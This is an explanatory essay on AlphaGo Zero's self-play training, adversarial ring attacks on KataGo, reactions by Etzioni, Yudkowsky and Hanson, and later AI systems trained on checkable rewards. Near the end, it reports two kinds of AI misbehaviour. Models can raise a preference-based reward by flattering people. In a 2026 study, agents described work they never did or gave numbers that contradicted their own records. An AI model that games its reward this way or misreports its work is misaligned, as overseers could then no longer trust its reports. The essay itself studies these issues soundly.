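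Yet ordinary amateurs could beat this opponent. Against it, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. Other people used it against several other leading programs.

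KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. This worked against the original attacker until it was trained further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Defence | Result of a newly trained attack |
|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | Won 47% at 4,096 visits (Wang and colleagues) |
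| More of these positions, to May 2024 | Won 56% at 65,536 visits (Tseng and colleagues) |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Won 81% at 512 visits; another attack won 42% at 65,536 (Tseng and colleagues) |
| A different type of neural network | Ring attacks still worked (Tseng and colleagues) |

The defences helped a little, mostly by making attacks harder when KataGo searched deeply. But the attack that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The new rings differed from the old ones in ways that matter little to a human player, so the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general danger.

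This supports Lanier's warning but not his explanation. KataGo learns from its own games, so imitation of people cannot be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays itself may never explore the strange positions an attacker would create. If they are right, that counts against Koch's view that self-play was likely the core of general intelligence.

AlphaGo Lee seems likely to have had the same weakness, since the attack worked on several programs with similar designs. Nobody has shown this, and DeepMind never released the program for others to test. A match against Lee would probably not have exposed the weakness, because the attack depends on moves that a professional would normally have no reason to play.

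## What did AlphaGo Zero show about learning without human data?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. It started with random moves, played only against itself, and became the strongest Go program DeepMind had built. DeepMind did give it the rules of Go, which let a program simulate any move and score any finished game. Much of the disagreement about what the result meant is about how many other problems can be simulated and scored this way.

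### How the training worked

AlphaGo Lee had one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced them with a single network that does both. It takes in the current board and the seven before it. It returns a probability for every possible move, p, and a forecast of the result, v, which runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Training then repeats four steps:

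1. Before each move, the program follows 1,600 lines of play in a tree search, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network alone scores the end of each line, so the program no longer plays games out quickly to see who wins.
2. The program turns the number of times the search tried each move into a new set of probabilities, π, and uses them to choose its move. These are usually better than p because the search has looked ahead.
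3. At the end of the game, the rules give the result, z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

Training does this by reducing a single number, the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the squared error in the forecast of the result.
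- −Σ π log p adds up, over all the moves, how badly the network's probabilities match those from the search. It is smallest when the two are equal.
- θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. Multiplied by c, which is 0.0001, it adds a small penalty that discourages the network from memorising particular games.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%, but the search tries them 800, 480 and 320 times, so the search's probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%. The middle term is 1.28, and it would fall to 1.03 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network forecasts 0.2 and the player goes on to win, the first term adds 0.64.

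After every 1,000 training steps, the new network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only after winning more than 55% of them. DeepMind ran this process twice, with networks of different sizes.

| Network | Training | Self-play games | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee | Won 100–0 |
| Larger | 40 days | 29 million | AlphaGo Master | Won 89–11 |

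The program learned in a somewhat different order from people. After three hours it was greedily capturing stones, like a human beginner, and after 19 hours its play showed the basics of territory. But it learned ladders, long capturing sequences that beginners learn early, only much later.

DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on human games. It was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program became the stronger player within a day. This is good evidence that imitating people can limit how well a program plays.

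The 100–0 score against AlphaGo Lee is weaker evidence, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In separate tests, two changes to the design each added about 600 rating points, and the final program was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it had the same design and learning method, but started from human games and used some hand-written features of the board. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above it, and some of that lead may have come from longer training.

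### What Greenemeier reported

Greenemeier opened his news report by saying that how AlphaGo Zero learned might matter more than its victories. Jon Fildes, a DeepMind spokesperson, told him that the program had discovered previously unknown corner sequences and come to prefer them. Fildes compared these with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, and called such moments a glimpse of AlphaGo's creativity.

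AlphaGo played move 37, a black stone, on the fifth line from the edge, which most professionals would have thought too far from the side so early in the game. DeepMind said AlphaGo's policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing there at about one in 10,000. Greenemeier quoted An Young-gil, a South Korean professional, who had called the move "rare and intriguing".

AlphaGo Lee had learned from human games, so move 37 doesn't show what a program can do without them. AlphaGo Zero's corner sequences are better evidence. After 47 hours of training, the one it played most often was one that professionals also play, and it later switched to a variation of its own. If creativity means finding moves that are both new and good, it is fair to call AlphaGo Zero creative. People have also learned from such moves. In 2023 Shin and colleagues analysed 5.8 million professional moves and found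 that players made better and more original decisions after AlphaGo appeared.

Greenemeier also reported DeepMind's hopes for the method. In the company blog post *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested that similar techniques might help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials.

The article is mostly accurate here, but it does not say that the version that lost 100–0 was AlphaGo Lee. Greenemeier called the loser the "predecessor program" just after mentioning the 3–0 win over Ke Jie, so most readers would take it to be AlphaGo Master. The mistake was easy to make. A blog summary, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), said that the previous best AlphaGo had lost 100–0, and a reader corrected it in the comments.

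A more serious error concerns TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. Scientific American said that AlphaGo Zero's training involved four of them, and Etzioni praised DeepMind for training the system on so few, but the program used four to play. Silver and colleagues listed 64 graphics processors and 19 servers just to adjust the larger project's networks, and generating the games must have taken far more hardware. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so playing 4.9 million such games in three days means running about 1,500 at once.

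The error made it look as if a university laboratory could repeat the result. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) gave a better idea of the resources required, noting that Google's immense computing power was still key. AlphaGo Zero also played far more games than any person has. Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000.

Greenemeier's statement that the program learned "without supervision" is harder to fault, since Silver and colleagues used almost the same words and nobody labelled any moves for it. But in machine learning, unsupervised learning usually means finding patterns in data without labels or rewards, and AlphaGo Zero received a reward after every game. Because of this difference, readers could misunderstand the end of the article, where Etzioni says that unsupervised training is the key to AI that can think for itself.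 They could take this as praise for AlphaGo Zero's method, but Etzioni probably meant learning without a predefined goal.

### Etzioni's objection

Etzioni called AlphaGo Zero a very impressive technical result. He said many people had used reinforcement learning before, but the technical work was new. He expected it to help AI master other games, but thought it would be "a mistake" to believe that researchers had learned something general about thinking or how to build general intelligence.

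Etzioni's reason was that the approach would not work on less structured problems, such as understanding language or controlling robots. These problems involve a more complicated range of situations and lack "a clear objective function". For example, readers can disagree about which of two summaries is better, so a program writing summaries has no clear equivalent of winning a game of Go. Etzioni wanted more research away from board games and predefined objectives.

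DeepMind's claims were narrower than the word "creativity" suggests. Silver and Hassabis had written only about "structured problems", and the Nature paper described the method as most directly applicable to two-player games in which both sides see everything. But the paper also noted that reinforcement learning methods first developed for games had since worked in robotics and industrial control, so Etzioni's claim about robots was already a little too strong.

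### Yudkowsky and Hanson on the speed of progress

Within days, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about what the result implied for the speed of AI progress, which Greenemeier's article did not discuss. For years they had disagreed about whether one AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, a jump that Yudkowsky calls "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts from many companies, so no single project would get far ahead.

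Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took the program as evidence for his side of that debate. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and produced a stronger player. A single laboratory had done this with a fairly simple design, and Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years. Yudkowsky agreed that AlphaGo was not general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play, but he replied that people had needed centuries to master the same system.

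Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. A system that could do most of the work in an economy, he said, would need complicated combinations of such tools. He later compared the program to a single large earthquake, which should barely change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen.

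Hanson was right that one game was thin evidence, and language models have since provided much more. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's early language models, which beat more specialised programs with a simple design and a lot of computing power. That favours Yudkowsky, but language models learned from human knowledge instead of discarding it, and several companies have stayed close behind one another, which is more like what Hanson expected.

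### Other games and proteins

Etzioni was right about games. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from scratch, with a separate network for each. It used the same loss formula as AlphaGo Zero, with draws scored as 0 (Silver 2017). In 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Critics said the settings had handicapped Stockfish, but in a fuller test of 1,000 games, which DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. Murray Campbell had predicted in 2016 that AlphaGo's method would not beat the best chess programs, but it did so with the changes DeepMind made for AlphaGo Zero.

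DeepMind also reached its protein goal, but with a different method. In 2020 its AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. AlphaFold 2 learned mainly through supervised learning on about 170,000 structures that scientists had measured over several decades. It also trained on some of its own confident predictions, but it did not use self-play. Protein folding has no opponent to play against, and a program has no quick way to check whether a predicted shape is correct.

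AlphaFold therefore depended on the kind of human work that AlphaGo Zero did not need, as did GNoME, DeepMind's 2023 materials program. GNoME learned from known crystals and used physics calculations to check its suggestions. Some chemists doubted that many of these suggestions were both new and useful.

### Language models and checkable answers

Etzioni's claim that the approach would not work for language has held up much less well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a version of its R1 language model. DeepSeek started with a model that had already learned from human text, then gave it mathematics and programming problems without worked solutions. The model wrote several answers to each problem. DeepSeek used simple rules to check them and trained the model to make the better answers more likely. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics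 competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%.

AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, was even closer to AlphaGo Zero. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's algorithm and earned a reward when Lean, a computer proof checker, verified one of its proofs. Together with a separate geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

AI systems have since moved well beyond school competitions. An early example was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Language models proposed changes to a program, automatic tests scored each version, and the models then built on the best versions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It relied on the same kind of automatic check, but did not retrain its models on the scores.

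But all of these systems started from models trained on human writing, so they did not learn without human data. Etzioni's objection still holds if "this approach" means self-play from random moves. His remark about unsupervised training seems to have held up better than the objection, because language models get most of their knowledge by predicting the next word of a text, which requires no labels from people.

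Developers have also found ways to create an objective where none existed. For the models behind ChatGPT, OpenAI asked people to compare answers, trained a network to predict their preferences and used the network's score as the reward. This made the models much more helpful. But a model can raise this score by flattering people, which isn't possible in Go because the rules determine who wins.

### Robots and open-ended work

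Robots have done well at physical tasks with a clear goal and a good simulator. In 2023 Swift, a drone that learned to race by reinforcement learning in simulation, beat three human champions. Household work is harder to simulate and score. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a November 2026 debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil expected AI to control robots at roughly human speed in simple tasks, such as folding laundry, by the following year. This is only one forecast, but it suggests that robotics was still well behind mathematics nine years after Etzioni's interview.

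The need for a clear reward may be the part of his objection that lasts. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Their evidence includes *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

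According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the system had six days and $3,000 worth of computing for each question. It ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on ideas too early and judged its own work too generously. The authors gave its papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

Two questions are a small sample, but *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a similar weakness in other sciences. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-ups to scientific papers, and none of the 135 follow-ups met all the conditions the scientists had set. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

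Agents can sometimes manage long, messy tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes one that built and published a simple iPhone app with a single avoidable human intervention. But Apple either accepts an app or rejects it, so even this task had a fairly clear measure of success.

A measurable goal is not always enough, though. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently discovered. The improvement was measurable, but the best attempts achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. AlphaGo Zero could examine 1,600 lines of play in less than half a second. Each test of a training technique costs money, so an agent gets far fewer chances to learn from its mistakes.
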